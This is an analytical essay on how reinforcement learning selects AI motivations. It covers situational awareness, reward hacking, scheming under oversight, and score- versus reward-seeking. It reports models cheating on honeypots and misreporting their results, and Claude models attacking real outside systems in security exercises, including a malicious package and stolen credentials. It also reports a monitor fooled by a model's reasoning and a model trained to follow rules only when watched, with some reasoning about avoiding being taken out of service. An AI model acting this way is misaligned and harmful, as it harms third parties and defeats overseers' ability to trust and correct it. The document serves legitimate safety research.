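peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried to measure such a change directly. The experiment used a honeypot, a task built to offer a tempting way to cheat. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs. The experimenter then added one line to the start of the prompt, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agent behavior, and the rate fell to 7%. The same line moved the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. Four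 days earlier, peralice had written about how models often keep cheating even when a test is obvious. Fable 5.2 seemed to be the first exception.

The drop suggests that Fable 5.2 uses information about its context when deciding whether to cheat, and that it lacked some of that information before. An AI with perfect awareness would already have known that the task was a test of its behavior, so it would have learned nothing new from the line. Alternatively, Fable 5.2 may have taken the line as a hint to behave well. The result for Fable 5.1 is harder to interpret, because Fable 5.1 may not have grasped what the line implied, or it may have known that it was in a test and cheated anyway. An AI that wants a high score could have a good reason to cheat on a benchmark if it expects to fool the grader.

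peralice called the result very tentative. The work took a couple of days, and because such runs are expensive, the comparison tested only one change to the prompt. The post's original title called Fable 5.2 "Very, Very Paranoid", but after a reader's comment peralice was less sure that this was true and changed it.

Fable 5.2 was also less honest than its scores on a broader set of honeypots had suggested. It appeared to cheat in about 10% of those runs, against about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model. In that 10%, the model had misreported its own solutions, giving numbers slightly different from the ones in its code, which looked at first like grader errors. It also cheated on a task from an ordinary coding benchmark that happened to have exploitable flaws. In peralice's judgment, Fable 5.2 lies and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does, and the large improvement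 is limited to specific situations that it can recognize.

### Mistaking the real world for a test

The opposite mistake has done more damage. In four incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, Claude models broke into outside parties' computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. Each exercise was a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the player breaks into a fictional target to retrieve a secret piece of text. The models were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

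Mythos 5 caused the most serious incident. It read that an employee of the fictional target regularly installed a Python package that did not yet exist in PyPI, the public repository for Python software. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name and wait. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and Mythos 5 used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's live database. Throughout, it wrote in its reasoning that the internet around it was a simulation.

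Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), appeared on July 30 and covered three of the incidents. Anthropic found the fourth in August, in transcripts that its first scan had missed. In July, Anthropic regarded the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September, Anthropic revised this judgment and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed.

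Part of the reason was a comparison between Mythos 5 during the incident and fresh copies of the same model. Researchers showed the copies each output from the incident separately and asked whether it came from a real or simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be real. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly labeled the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. It described the output as part of the simulation in 72% and didn't address whether it was real in the rest. The model therefore had the knowledge to recognize the real internet but mostly failed to apply it.

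Its answers also changed during the run. Researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after settling on the plan, the model acknowledged in about 88% of its answers that they might. That share fell to about 15% by its 250th action and later almost to zero. It then jumped to about 40% after a compaction, when the software condenses a long history so that the model can keep working. No single measure of situational awareness would capture this variation, because the same model was fairly well informed at some points in the run and badly misinformed at others.

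Another experiment tested whether the stated belief caused the behavior. Researchers went back to the moment just before Mythos 5 committed to the upload, added signs that the internet was real, and let the model continue. It mentioned that the target might be real in about 88% of continuations, up from about 11%, but still took actions outside its sandbox about 45% of the time, much as before. Only a line explicitly stating that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route. Even then, in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated place to upload the package instead.

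This makes it hard to say whether Mythos 5 had a false belief or didn't care enough whether the belief was true. Mallen and Shlegeris note that an AI's beliefs can be hard to distinguish from its motivations. An agent may attack a server because it thinks the attack is harmless or because it doesn't mind causing harm. The experiment partly separates the two explanations, since changing a belief should change the behavior that depends on it. Weak evidence that the situation was real had little effect on Mythos 5's behavior, while unmistakable evidence had a large effect.

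Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognized that it had found a real company, whose name almost matched the fictional target's, but assumed that the company had agreed to take part. Further proof that the company was real didn't change its behavior. But a banner saying that access was not permitted reduced the share of continuations in which it touched the company's system from about 69% to 23%, and an explicit note from the operator reduced it to zero. Opus 4.7 does seem to have been acting on a false belief about what it was allowed to do.

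An unreleased research model spent roughly 50,000 tokens (pieces of text) testing whether the internet was real, and wrongly concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. Copies of the model that saw the same evidence one piece at a time judged 66% of it to be real, compared with 31% for the model itself. When researchers repeated this part of the run, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time. More thinking did not solve the problem, because the model held evidence of a real internet to a higher standard than evidence of a fake one.

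Newer models do better. When researchers placed Claude Mythos 5.1 in the Mythos 5 transcript and asked whether the systems were real, it said yes about 65% of the time, while Mythos 5 rarely did. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 33%, and Claude Opus 5 in 31%. The two newer models took such actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right in these tests, so it is hard to tell whether they were judging the context well or using the simulation as an excuse.

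### What the grader rewards

A model may know that a grader exists without knowing what it rewards. The model that answered 6 instead of 7 was guessing at an answer key it could not see, and such guesses can be wrong even when the model can see the grader's rules. In one coding exercise, the model DeepSeek V4 Pro had to make a program draw charts faster without changing how they looked. It worked out several times that the automatic checks would not test the charts' appearance. It still wondered whether a human reviewer might reject its work, even though it had been told in its instructions that nobody reviewed such changes by hand.

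Models also don't always act on what someone tells them about grading. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three prompts. With no instruction about cheating, the models cheated 33.0% of the time, for instance by searching the internet for published solutions. The strictest prompt listed the forbidden behaviors and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. It reduced the rate to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some exercises by cheating, and the warning made cheating more common for four. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches toward probing the system that ran the test.

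An AI that wanted to pass, believed the warning and expected to be caught would have stopped. The models that continued may have doubted the warning or expected to escape notice, so they might still have been planning well, but from different beliefs. They may also have been acting out of habit. For most of the models, though, a sentence about the grader substantially changed their behavior, so their beliefs about grading must affect what they do. The experiment doesn't show how accurate those beliefs are when nobody tells them the rules.

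### Planning and carrying out the plan

In the incidents, the AIs were good at carrying out long plans. Each run took about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Mythos 5 needed a PyPI account to publish its package, and an email address to open the account. It tried many email providers, looked for a phone number to register with, and searched for cryptocurrency to pay for one. It eventually found a free disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked. An AI with a fixed goal and this much persistence fits the behavioral selection model's description of a competent X-seeker fairly well.

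Mythos 5's judgment about the plan as a whole was much worse. It never systematically tested whether the internet was real, though its plan depended on the answer. Anthropic noted that much of what the plan required, such as hunting for cryptocurrency, was unlikely to be part of such an exercise. The 15 systems that installed the package were also not the target. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new packages for malicious code.

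Momentum may be part of the explanation. Researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, and varied how many of the model's own turns came between the reminder and the harmful action. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time with no turns in between, 55% with one, 45% with two and 40% with three. Without a reminder, it never stopped. The task and the rule stayed the same over those turns, so a planner that weighed the consequences afresh each time should have stopped equally often. Anthropic found the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth.

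Such decisions can be unreliable. The research model eventually recognized a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped its attack, but when researchers reran the transcript from that point, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases. When they gave it a command for abandoning a broken task without penalty, it used the command every time, shortly after its original target disappeared. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to quit eight times, but the quit command did not work. Some of what looks like single-minded pursuit of a goal may therefore come from having no accepted way to stop.

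The behavioral selection model can describe momentum as a separate motivation, a drive to continue whatever the AI is already doing. This preserves the assumption that the AI plans well by adding another drive to the kludge. Alternatively, the AI may have a single goal and plan poorly. Both descriptions fit the same transcripts, but better planning would help only if the second is correct.

### The AI's knowledge of its own motives

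Models are least reliable when describing themselves. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 follow-up questions, it gave contradictory answers. It once put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was going ahead despite that chance, it called the 5% a lazy hedge and lowered it to between 1% and 2%. In 56% of the cases where it admitted possible harm and was then asked this question, it switched to claiming certainty that everything was simulated. It stopped or reduced its activity in only 7% of them. It was also about twice as likely to acknowledge possible harm (27% against 13%) when questioned in a private note that the operators would not read.

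The research model admitted its bias more readily, but this changed its behavior little. When asked whether it would continue if it knew for certain that the target was real, it said no in 225 of 300 responses. In 210 of those 225, it then carried on with the task, usually arguing that the target was simulated. A model's prediction of what it would do under a given condition is of little use when the model can always decide that the condition doesn't hold.

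These results are uncertain because Anthropic found that the wording of a question affected the answer, so a model that concedes its bias may only be agreeing with the questioner. Anthropic also looked for signs that Mythos 5 knew the internet was real even when it referred to a simulation. In 44 of 234 actions where the model made such a reference, an interpretability tool translated its internal activity as a sign that the internet was real. Such tools can invent explanations, and Anthropic considered this evidence weak. It found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading in its reasoning.

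The same kind of mistake occurs in ordinary programming work. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* calls it "self-delusion" about what the user wants, and cites transcripts in which OpenAI's o3 rationalized its reward hacking as following the user's intent. DeepSeek V4 Pro did something similar in the chart exercise. In one run, it met the speed target by changing almost everything about how the charts looked. It reasoned that the change "might be considered a feature, not a bug" and submitted the work as a success without mentioning it. The model did this in only two of 77 runs, but in those runs it found an acceptable description for something it had earlier rejected.

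The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that every model it had tested for cheating tried to cheat. The models did not reliably admit this when asked, and often had not reasoned about it in writing beforehand. A model that gives a false report could therefore be lying, sincerely mistaken, or producing a summary without considering what it had done.

Training itself could give an AI false beliefs about what its developers want. Mallen and Shlegeris imagine an AI that wants to do what its developers intend and gets a low reward for refusing to hardcode the answer to a faulty test. Reinforcement learning might make the AI want to hardcode answers, or it might leave the AI's motives unchanged and teach it the false belief that developers like hardcoded answers. Both changes would earn the same reward in training, but if developers later convinced the AI that they don't want hardcoded answers,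 only the AI with the false belief would have a reason to stop.

A model's mistaken account of its situation can also mislead the monitors that developers use to catch dangerous behavior. One of Anthropic's monitors, itself a Claude model, read Mythos 5's reasoning along with its actions and flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. When researchers removed the reasoning, leaving only the instructions, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half.

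Current systems come closest to meeting the assumption in their general knowledge of training and their ability to carry out long tasks. They understand their present context and their graders well enough for both to affect their behavior, but not reliably enough for one graph to represent both their beliefs and the world. This understanding is improving quickly, as the difference between Fable 5.1 and 5.2 suggests. Models' reports of their own motives are unreliable, and the replays of Mythos 5 suggest that developers learn more by changing what a model believes and observing what it does next.

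## Which motivations does training favor when knowledge and planning are limited?

When an AI is partly wrong about the consequences of its actions, training favors motivations that need few correct beliefs to produce rewarded behavior. An AI that habitually edits code until the failing tests pass needs almost no such beliefs, while one that wants power after deployment needs many, because it has to work out why repairing a date converter today would help. Near the end of their post, Mallen and Shlegeris make this point, writing that the fitness of a distant goal, such as long-run paperclips, seems to depend more on the quality of the AI's decisions than the fitness of a motivation closer to the rewarded actions does.

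### Distance from rewarded behavior

An X-seeker reasons backward from X to an action using the graph it believes in, B, and training reinforces that action according to the graph of real consequences, G. At each inference along the way, the two graphs may disagree. As a simple illustration, suppose an AI needs n correct inferences to find the rewarded action, gets each one right with probability q regardless of the others, and earns nothing if any of them is wrong. If full reward is R, then

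expected reward = R · qⁿ ≈ R · [1 − n(1 − q)]

The approximation holds when mistakes are rare. Under it, each extra inference reduces reward by about the same amount. The table applies the formula to the coding agent, with q = 98% and R = 15.

| Motivation | What the agent has to get right | Inferences | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | A test is failing, which is the cue to edit | 1 | 14.7 |
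| Reward-seeker | Something will grade the work, what it rewards, and which edit achieves that | 3 | 14.1 |
| Influence-seeker | All of that, and that reward increases its influence | 4 | 13.8 |
| Schemer | All of that, that influence will serve its long-term goal, and that now is not the time to pursue the goal directly | 6 | 13.3 |

The counts are rough, but there is a good reason for the order. In training, a schemer gets what it wants by earning reward, so it needs all the knowledge a reward-seeker needs, plus a reason to care about reward. An AI that only wants graders to judge its work highly would need slightly less knowledge than a reward-seeker, because it doesn't need to know whether training uses their judgment. This disadvantage of more distant motivations is separate from the speed prior, which disfavors long reasoning even when it is correct.

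The formula probably overstates the disadvantage of limited knowledge and planning. Many mistakes are harmless. For example, a schemer may misunderstand how developers choose which model to deploy and still conclude that it should pass the tests. An AI can also store most of its conclusions about how to earn reward and reuse them, as Mallen notes in the Redwood Research post on fitness-seekers. A schemer could likewise rely on trained habits for everyday tasks, but it has to know when to override them, or it will behave just like an AI that has only the habits. It can't decide this in advance, because the answer depends on its current context.

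Limited knowledge also helps the motivation developers intended. In the earlier worked example, a reward-seeker earned 15 points to an honest agent's 12. If the reward-seeker finds only half of the extra points on average, it earns 13.5. After 100 updates, its weight relative to the honest agent has grown by a factor of about 4.5 instead of 20. This benefit to the honest agent shrinks as models learn more about their graders.

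### Schemers and false opportunities

A schemer has to watch for chances to pursue its real goal, and during training nearly all such chances are fake. Suppose a schemer meets an apparent opportunity, such as a way to copy its own weights, in 5% of episodes. It mistakes 20% of these for real ones, acts on them and loses all 15 points each time. The average cost per episode is

0.05 × 0.20 × 15 = 0.15 points

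A reward-seeker that ignores these opportunities doesn't lose reward this way. With the same step size of 0.01, the schemer's weight relative to the reward-seeker falls to exp(−0.15), or 86%, of its starting value after 100 updates, and to exp(−3), or 5%, after 2,000. A mistake that affects one episode in a hundred can remove most of a schemer's influence if training continues long enough.

The result depends heavily on how well the AI recognizes its context. If the schemer misjudges only 2% of the opportunities, its loss of reward falls to 0.015 points, and it keeps 74% of its relative weight after 2,000 updates. Training also favors caution, because acting on a fake opportunity lowers reward while ignoring an opportunity does not. A schemer that acts only when it is nearly certain an opportunity is real may never make a mistake that lowers its reward in training, in which case training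 would not select against it.

Mallen and Shlegeris expect the problem to be smaller for influence-seekers, intended motivations and some kludges, because none of these leads an AI to look for chances to attack that would reduce its fitness. A schemer that attacks a fake target can lose reward, and developers who catch it may also retrain it or decide not to deploy it.

Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, a set of simulations by an AI alignment research group, suggests a related reason why models may find it hard to fake good behavior. When a model does what its developers want, an honest motive and a scheming motive may both push it toward that action. The scheming motive sometimes pushes it to defect instead, so it is a slightly less reliable cause of the rewarded action. Training might then shift influence to the honest motive, even if that motive starts with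 much less. Geodesic raises this as a research question and has not shown that it happens.

### Habits and unfamiliar tasks

Habits have the opposite weakness: they need few inferences but may not fit an unfamiliar task. Suppose a reward-seeker fails on 4% of all tasks. A habit fails on 1% of familiar tasks but 60% of new ones. If u is the share of new tasks, the habit does better when

0.01(1 − u) + 0.60u < 0.04

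The habit earns more than the reward-seeker only when u, the share of new tasks, is below about 5%. With no new tasks, the habit earns 14.85 points on average and the reward-seeker earns 14.4. If 20% of the tasks are new, the habit's average falls to 13.08, and 100 updates increase the reward-seeker's weight relative to the habit's by a factor of about 3.7.

If the AI understands its graders less well, so that the reward-seeker fails on 10% of tasks, training favors the habit until new tasks make up about 15% of the total. Poor situational awareness therefore widens the range of training conditions that favor habits. The example still favors the reward-seeker, though, because it assumes that the AI understands unfamiliar graders as well as familiar ones.

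As the AI practices a new task, reinforcement learning can build a habit for it, so a general motivation keeps its advantage only if developers keep adding tasks that existing habits don't cover. Mallen suspects that AIs with such habits are less dangerous than fitness-seekers, partly because they behave coherently only in familiar circumstances.

### Learnability

These examples give each motivation a fixed level of skill. *Physics of RL*, a post that turns the behavioral selection model into a mathematical toy model, lets skill improve during training and calls the rate of improvement "learnability". An AI that thinks about what its grader wants might improve faster by trying better strategies or applying lessons from one task to another. Training could then favor its motivation even if it earned less reward at first.

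The post divides episodes into those in which the AI reasons about reward and those in which it doesn't. It uses "reward-seeking" in the broad sense, which includes schemers. In each environment, or type of training task,

average reward = p · s + (1 − p) · h

Here p is the probability that the AI reasons about reward, s is its average reward when it does, and h is its average reward when it relies on habits that work in that environment. The post keeps these quantities between 0 and 1 by writing each as a sigmoid, an S-shaped function, of an unrestricted variable: p = σ(z), s = σ(x) and h = σ(y). Gradient ascent on the average reward, with a separate learning speed for each skill, then gives

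dz/dt = p(1 − p)(s − h)

dx/dt = aₛ · p · s(1 − s)

dy/dt = aₕ · (1 − p) · h(1 − h)

The constants aₛ and aₕ represent how learnable the two skills are. Reasoning about reward becomes more common when it earns more reward than habits do, but only slowly while it is rare. Each skill improves in proportion to how often the AI uses it, so an AI that seldom reasons about reward gets better at it slowly, and in the meantime its habits may come to earn as much reward.

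Training in a single environment can favor reward-seeking over habits if reward-seeking starts out more effective and habits improve slowly enough. It can also favor reward-seeking that starts out less effective but improves fast enough to overtake the habits. With N similar environments, improvements happen 1 + (N − 1)c times as fast, where c is the fraction of an improvement that carries over from one environment to another. Adding environments therefore helps reward-seeking if reasoning about reward transfers well and habits hardly transfer, because the reasoning then improves much faster while the habits improve at about the same rate as before.

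The post's main result is a scaling law: the less likely an AI is to reason about reward at the start, the more environments it takes for reward-seeking to dominate. On a log-log plot, the boundary where reward-seeking begins to dominate is roughly a straight line. In the equations above, if p starts ten times smaller, training needs about ten times as many environments. The pattern also appeared in simulations with up to 10,000 environments that differed in their starting conditions and in their similarity to one another. These simulations assumed that reasoning about reward helps on average and transfers at least as well as habits do.

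These assumptions could be wrong. One commenter suggested that drives specific to a context might make the best strategies in that context more noticeable and easier to learn. Another pointed out that the model has no penalty for learning a skill. If an AI needs the local skill anyway to carry out what it thinks the grader wants, it might do better to improve that skill than to learn to reason about graders as well. The post also assumes that practice with habits doesn't improve reward-seeking, and notes that reward-seeking would be easier to reach if it did. All its results come from simulations of the equations, and it proposes testing them on language models in which researchers can set the skills and measure the transfer.

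### An experiment on scheming under oversight

The toy model doesn't distinguish reward-seekers from schemers, since both reason about reward. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning removes a weak tendency to scheme when the reward gives scheming no advantage. They used synthetic documents and example tasks to teach Kimi K2.6, a language model whose weights anyone can download, to value the total help it gives people over time and to treat rules as means to an end. They also taught it to recognize signs of oversight. None of this material showed a model behaving differently when watched.

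The researchers then trained the model in three settings, each with a company rule that required it to serve some users less well. A sales agent had to push an expensive plan, a coding agent had to leave errors unfixed for users who didn't pay, and an assistant had to send questions on sensitive topics to a weaker model. Following the rule earned more reward than breaking it. Every training episode was monitored, and the model could find this out, so always following the rule earned the same reward as following it only when monitored.

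The table shows how often the model followed the rule before reinforcement learning, and the gap between monitored and unmonitored episodes before and after. The final column averages four training runs.

| Setting | Monitored, before | Unmonitored, before | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 9.9% | 0% | 10 points | 95 points |
| Coding | 1.0% | 0% | 1 point | 61 points |
| Sensitive questions | 19.4% | 1.4% | 18 points | 43 points |

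At first, the model almost never followed the rules when unmonitored, so the gap could grow only if it followed them more often when monitored. It did, and much of this increase did not carry over to unmonitored episodes. Based on the model's written reasoning, a classifier found that it was complying because of the consequences of oversight in 92% to 100% of cases, up from 2% to 26%. In one transcript from before reinforcement learning, the model weighed overcharging a nonprofit against the risk of being taken out of service and losing the chance to help future users.

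Most of this effect depended on the traits implanted by earlier training, which reinforcement learning then strengthened. A comparison model without those traits went through the same reinforcement learning and showed no such gap in two settings. In the sales setting it showed a smaller gap, which the researchers attribute to rule-following that had not yet spread to unmonitored episodes.

The experiment also gave the schemer an unusually easy task. A file showed the model whether it was being monitored, and the company's policy stated that breaking the rule could halt its deployment. The model didn't have to infer either fact, and it never faced a fake opportunity that looked unmonitored. In terms of the earlier example, it made almost no mistakes that hurt it in training. The result supports the prediction that training won't remove a schemer that knows its context, but it doesn't show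 that a schemer that often misjudged its context would survive.

The behavior transferred among the three settings, which had similar structures, but not to an independent test in which the model had to summarize a recommendation to replace it. In that test, the model misrepresented the recommendation in 13% of cases before reinforcement learning and in 4.5% to 11% afterward. The researchers fully reproduced the main result on one other model and partly on another, but not on the Nemotron models. They chose the wording of the users' requests to produce as much scheming reasoning as possible, and had not yet checked their classifiers against human judgments. Each run lasted only 20 training steps. In some runs the gap peaked early and then shrank, so longer training might have made the model follow the rules everywhere.

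### Path dependence and failed exploration

Mallen and Shlegeris imagine an AI that tries a reward hack early in training, gets caught a few times and never tries it again, even though a subtle version of the hack would get more reward than honest work. They consider this kind of path dependence somewhat plausible, and they concede that if it is strong, their model won't be very helpful for predicting an AI's motivations. One graph of a typical episode would not be enough, because the effect of each update would depend on the cognitive patterns left by earlier updates.

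A reward-seeker with perfect knowledge would avoid this trap because it would know that the grader doesn't detect the subtle hack, and could use the hack without first discovering it by accident. A less informed AI may conclude from a few penalties that all such hacks fail. This kind of path dependence therefore results partly from limited knowledge.

In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured how rare an action can be before reinforcement learning fails to find it. They trained small language models on a text game in which a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only another tool, such as a hammer, will work. After two failures with the key, switching tools is the better choice. When the pretraining data showed the switch in 1 of 23 such decisions, 9 of 10 runs learned it if the algorithm compared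 small groups of attempts. When the data showed it in 1 of 232 decisions or fewer, none of 90 runs learned it, and reinforcement learning reduced the switch's already low probability by a quarter to a half.

The researchers could predict which runs would succeed by counting groups. The algorithm compares several attempts at the same problem, as in the earlier example of four attempts at one bug, and learns nothing from a group in which all the attempts succeed or all fail. What matters is the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt uses the new action and wins. If that chance is u for each attempt, then M groups of k attempts give

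expected successful groups = M · [1 − (1 − u)ᵏ]

With about 10 such groups, a run had a 10% chance of learning the switch. The chance rose to 50% with about 35 groups and 90% with about 80.

By this formula, a few early penalties could make an AI much less likely to learn a reward hack. Suppose developers run 6,400 groups of 16 attempts. If the AI tries the hack and gets away with it once in every 1,000 attempts, about 102 groups will contain a success. If penalties make this ten times rarer, only about 10 will. If the game's thresholds applied, the AI's chance of learning the hack would fall from over 90% to about 10%. The thresholds for a large language model are unknown, and even in the game they changed with the training method.

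More training can reverse such a failure. With four to eight times as much experience, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that none had learned with the original amount. An AI that gives up a hack after early penalties may therefore return to it in a longer training run, as long as it still tries the hack occasionally.

An AI can also fail to learn the intended behavior because it never tries it during training. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) trained agents in AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small games that test for unsafe behavior. The agents never tried the safe or optimal strategy, so training could not reinforce it. The researchers tried rewarding individual steps, changing the prompt, varying how much history the agents saw and encouraging more random actions, but none of these readily solved the problem.

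Starting conditions can matter even when the AI tries every option. The earlier worked example used an exponential rule under which motivations with equal reward kept their original odds. Policy-gradient training can behave differently. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyzed an AI that chooses among fixed policies, where policy i has probability wᵢ and average reward rᵢ. If η is the quantity that sets these probabilities through a softmax function, gradient ascent gives

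dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ · (rᵢ − average reward)

A common policy changes faster than a rare one because the AI samples it more often. Barzdukas and colleagues proved that policies that earn less than the highest reward eventually disappear, and that among the best policies, those that start out more likely pull further ahead.

Under this rule, when the intended motivation in the worked example has fallen from 90% to 31% of the influence, the kludge has 55%, the reward-seeker 11% and the schemer 3%. The kludge then has about 20 times the schemer's influence, up from six times at the start. The rule also weakens the penalty for misjudging opportunities, because a schemer with 1% of the influence rarely acts and so rarely makes those mistakes. How common a motivation is before reinforcement learning may therefore matter more than the exponential rule implies.

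Random sampling makes the outcome depend partly on luck. Geodesic simulated an AI that could do a task honestly, which worked 80% of the time, or use a hack that always worked. If the hack started out rare enough, the AI learned the honest method first and switched to the hack only after more training. When the simulation updated on small random samples, as real training does, some runs happened to try the hack early and learned it, even though they would otherwise still have been honest after the same number of steps.

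An AI may also learn to take an action in a situation where it has never tried that action. In most runs of the key-and-chest game, the model learned to switch tools for all nine tested obstacles or for none. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one obstacle during reinforcement learning, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. It had learned from the other obstacles to try the alternative tool when the first one failed. An AI that learned to reason about graders in some tasks might similarly return to a hack it had given up in another.

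## Why might an AI care about a score rather than reward?

The reward-seeker in the earlier examples wants the number that changes its weights. An AI could get just as much reward in training while wanting a slightly different result. When a coding agent finishes a task, a grader judges the work, the training system logs the result, and the algorithm uses it to update the weights. The grader's judgment, the logged result and the number used in the update normally agree, so AIs that want different ones behave alike. The table lists events that would make them behave differently.

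| What the AI wants | An event that would satisfy it | An event that would disappoint it |
|---|---|---|
| A high number in the weight update | A bug lets it replace the number after its work fails every test | The work passes, but the algorithm receives a zero by mistake |
| A high number in the log | Someone changes the entry to the maximum after the update | A disk error erases a perfect entry |
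| The grader's approval | The grader passes broken code, and nobody records the result | A careless reviewer fails excellent code |
| To meet the criteria it believes apply | The work has everything the grader looks for, but the reviewer marks it down by mistake | It passes by luck and then learns that it misread the criteria |
| To look successful | A user is impressed by a summary that leaves out a failed test | The user finds the failure, though the grader didn't count it |

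A score-seeker is an AI that wants to meet the criteria it believes apply. Its score is how well it meets those criteria, not a number stored somewhere. Redwood Research compares this score to a grade, in a proposal for giving AIs a relatively harmless version of the motive. Some students want to deserve a good grade, whatever the teacher writes down. If the teacher records too low a grade by mistake, such a student can still take pride in an essay that has everything the teacher was looking for. Breaking into the school's computer to change a C to an A wouldn't satisfy this student.

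The comparison makes score-seeking sound more honest than it is. In Redwood's example, a score-seeking AI that can't pass its tests calls sys.exit(0), which ends the program and reports success. A student who did the equivalent in an exam would not deserve the grade. A score-seeker therefore cares about the criteria the grader actually applies, including their flaws. A closer match might be a student who has worked out which opinions a professor likes and is proud of getting them right.

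Wanting a high score and wanting the grader's approval differ only when the grader misapplies its own standards, so the two will often be impossible to tell apart. In Redwood Research's post on fitness-seekers, Mallen uses "reward-seeker" for AIs with either motive, as well as AIs that want the literal number. Wanting to look successful is a less specific goal, because it depends on who is looking. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* speculates that today's models have a fairly general drive to look successful, though a kludge of narrower motives may produce much of the behavior.

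### Arguments for score

An AI may come to care about a score rather than reward because training strengthens the thoughts that lead to rewarded actions, and thoughts about the score are more useful while the AI works. A coding agent can use the thought "the tests will check leap years", but it rarely needs to think about what happens to its weights afterward. The flagged reasoning from Mythos 5's training fits this pattern, since much of it concerned what the tests would check or what the answer key contained. That an AI doesn't normally observe its reward is a weaker reason, because it usually doesn't see the grader's final verdict either, and it can want things it will never observe, such as paperclips in the distant future.

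In pretraining, models also learn how people behave when they want to be judged well, because people write constantly about exams, competitions and job reviews. But models also learn about reward, so pretraining makes both goals available. It favors score only if the idea of doing well on a test is more familiar than the idea of reward, or applies to more training tasks. Both seem likely, though nobody has shown that they determine which goal a model adopts.

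Selection does little to favor either goal over the other. If the training algorithm uses the grader's score unchanged as the reward and the AI understands the grader, a score-seeker and a reward-seeker get the same reward in every episode, so their relative odds stay fixed under the exponential rule from the earlier worked example. This is no reason to expect score-seeking in particular, but a modest advantage from pretraining could last through a long training run.

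The remaining argument is that in deployment, a customer's request comes with standards but often with no reward, so a score-seeker can still consider how someone would judge the work. A reward-seeker might act on the chance that it is still in training, and Mallen distinguishes two ways it could treat that chance. A "conditioning" reward-seeker acts as though it is in training, however strong the evidence against this, and tries to imagine the most likely way that could be true. A non-conditioning one gives reward less weight as it becomes more confident that it is in deployment, and its other motives come to determine its behavior.

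A non-conditioning reward-seeker loses reward when it mistakes its context. Suppose it wrongly concludes in 10% of training episodes that it is in deployment, and loses 2 points each time because it makes less effort, for an average loss of 0.2 points per episode. With the same step size of 0.01 as before, its weight relative to a score-seeker falls to 82% of its starting value after 100 updates and 14% after 1,000. A conditioning reward-seeker avoids this loss, so training may favor it instead of a score-seeker. Mallen adds that the pressure may be weak if the AI is never as confident during training that it is in deployment as it will be later. The argument for score-seeking is therefore strongest when AIs often mistake training for deployment.

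### When would a reward-seeker earn more?

An AI that wants reward and fully understands its training will get at least as much reward as a score-seeker, and more wherever reward and score differ. If a bug lets it overwrite the number that the training algorithm uses, it will do so even if its work fails the tests and the logged score is zero, whereas a score-seeker has no reason to. Reward and score can also differ when a prompt misdescribes the grading. Redwood notes that training tasks often include false statements, such as that a user needs help with some code. If, according to the prompt, a reader will judge a program's clarity, but only tests determine the reward, a score-seeker that trusts the prompt will spend effort on comments that don't increase its reward.

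How often this happens depends on the training setup. Models probably rarely get a chance to overwrite the reward itself, because the code that passes the verdict to the algorithm normally runs outside their reach. Most familiar reward hacks serve both goals. When the small model in *Steering RL Training* overwrote the function that ran its tests, it changed both the verdict and the reward, so an AI that wanted the verdict would have done the same. Misleading descriptions of grading are probably more common than chances to overwrite the reward, but training can correct a score-seeker's beliefs about the criteria without changing what it wants. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* predicts that AIs of this general kind will adapt to new rewards after few examples, because they mainly need to learn what now counts as doing well.

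A reward-seeker also has to recognize the exceptions. Imagine that one episode in 1,000 offers a real chance to earn 5 extra points by pursuing reward at the expense of score. A perfectly informed reward-seeker gains 0.005 points per episode on average, which multiplies its weight relative to a score-seeker by about 1.6 over 10,000 updates. A less informed one notices only half of these chances. In one episode in 200 it also sees a chance that isn't there, perhaps wasting time on a file that has no effect on training, and loses 2 points. Its average change is

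0.001 × 0.5 × 5 − 0.005 × 2 = −0.0075 points

After 10,000 updates, the reward-seeker's relative weight has fallen to 47% of its starting value. The score-seeker wins in this case because it never looks for such opportunities.

The result reverses if score and reward often differ. If one episode in 20 offers a real opportunity to exploit the difference, the less informed reward-seeker gains 0.115 points on average and roughly triples its relative weight in 1,000 updates, while the perfectly informed one multiplies its weight by about 12. The case for score is strongest when graders' scores are rarely altered before they reach the training algorithm and AIs are bad at telling when they have been. Better situational awareness weakens that case only if there are opportunities to exploit.

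### Turner's case against reward as a goal

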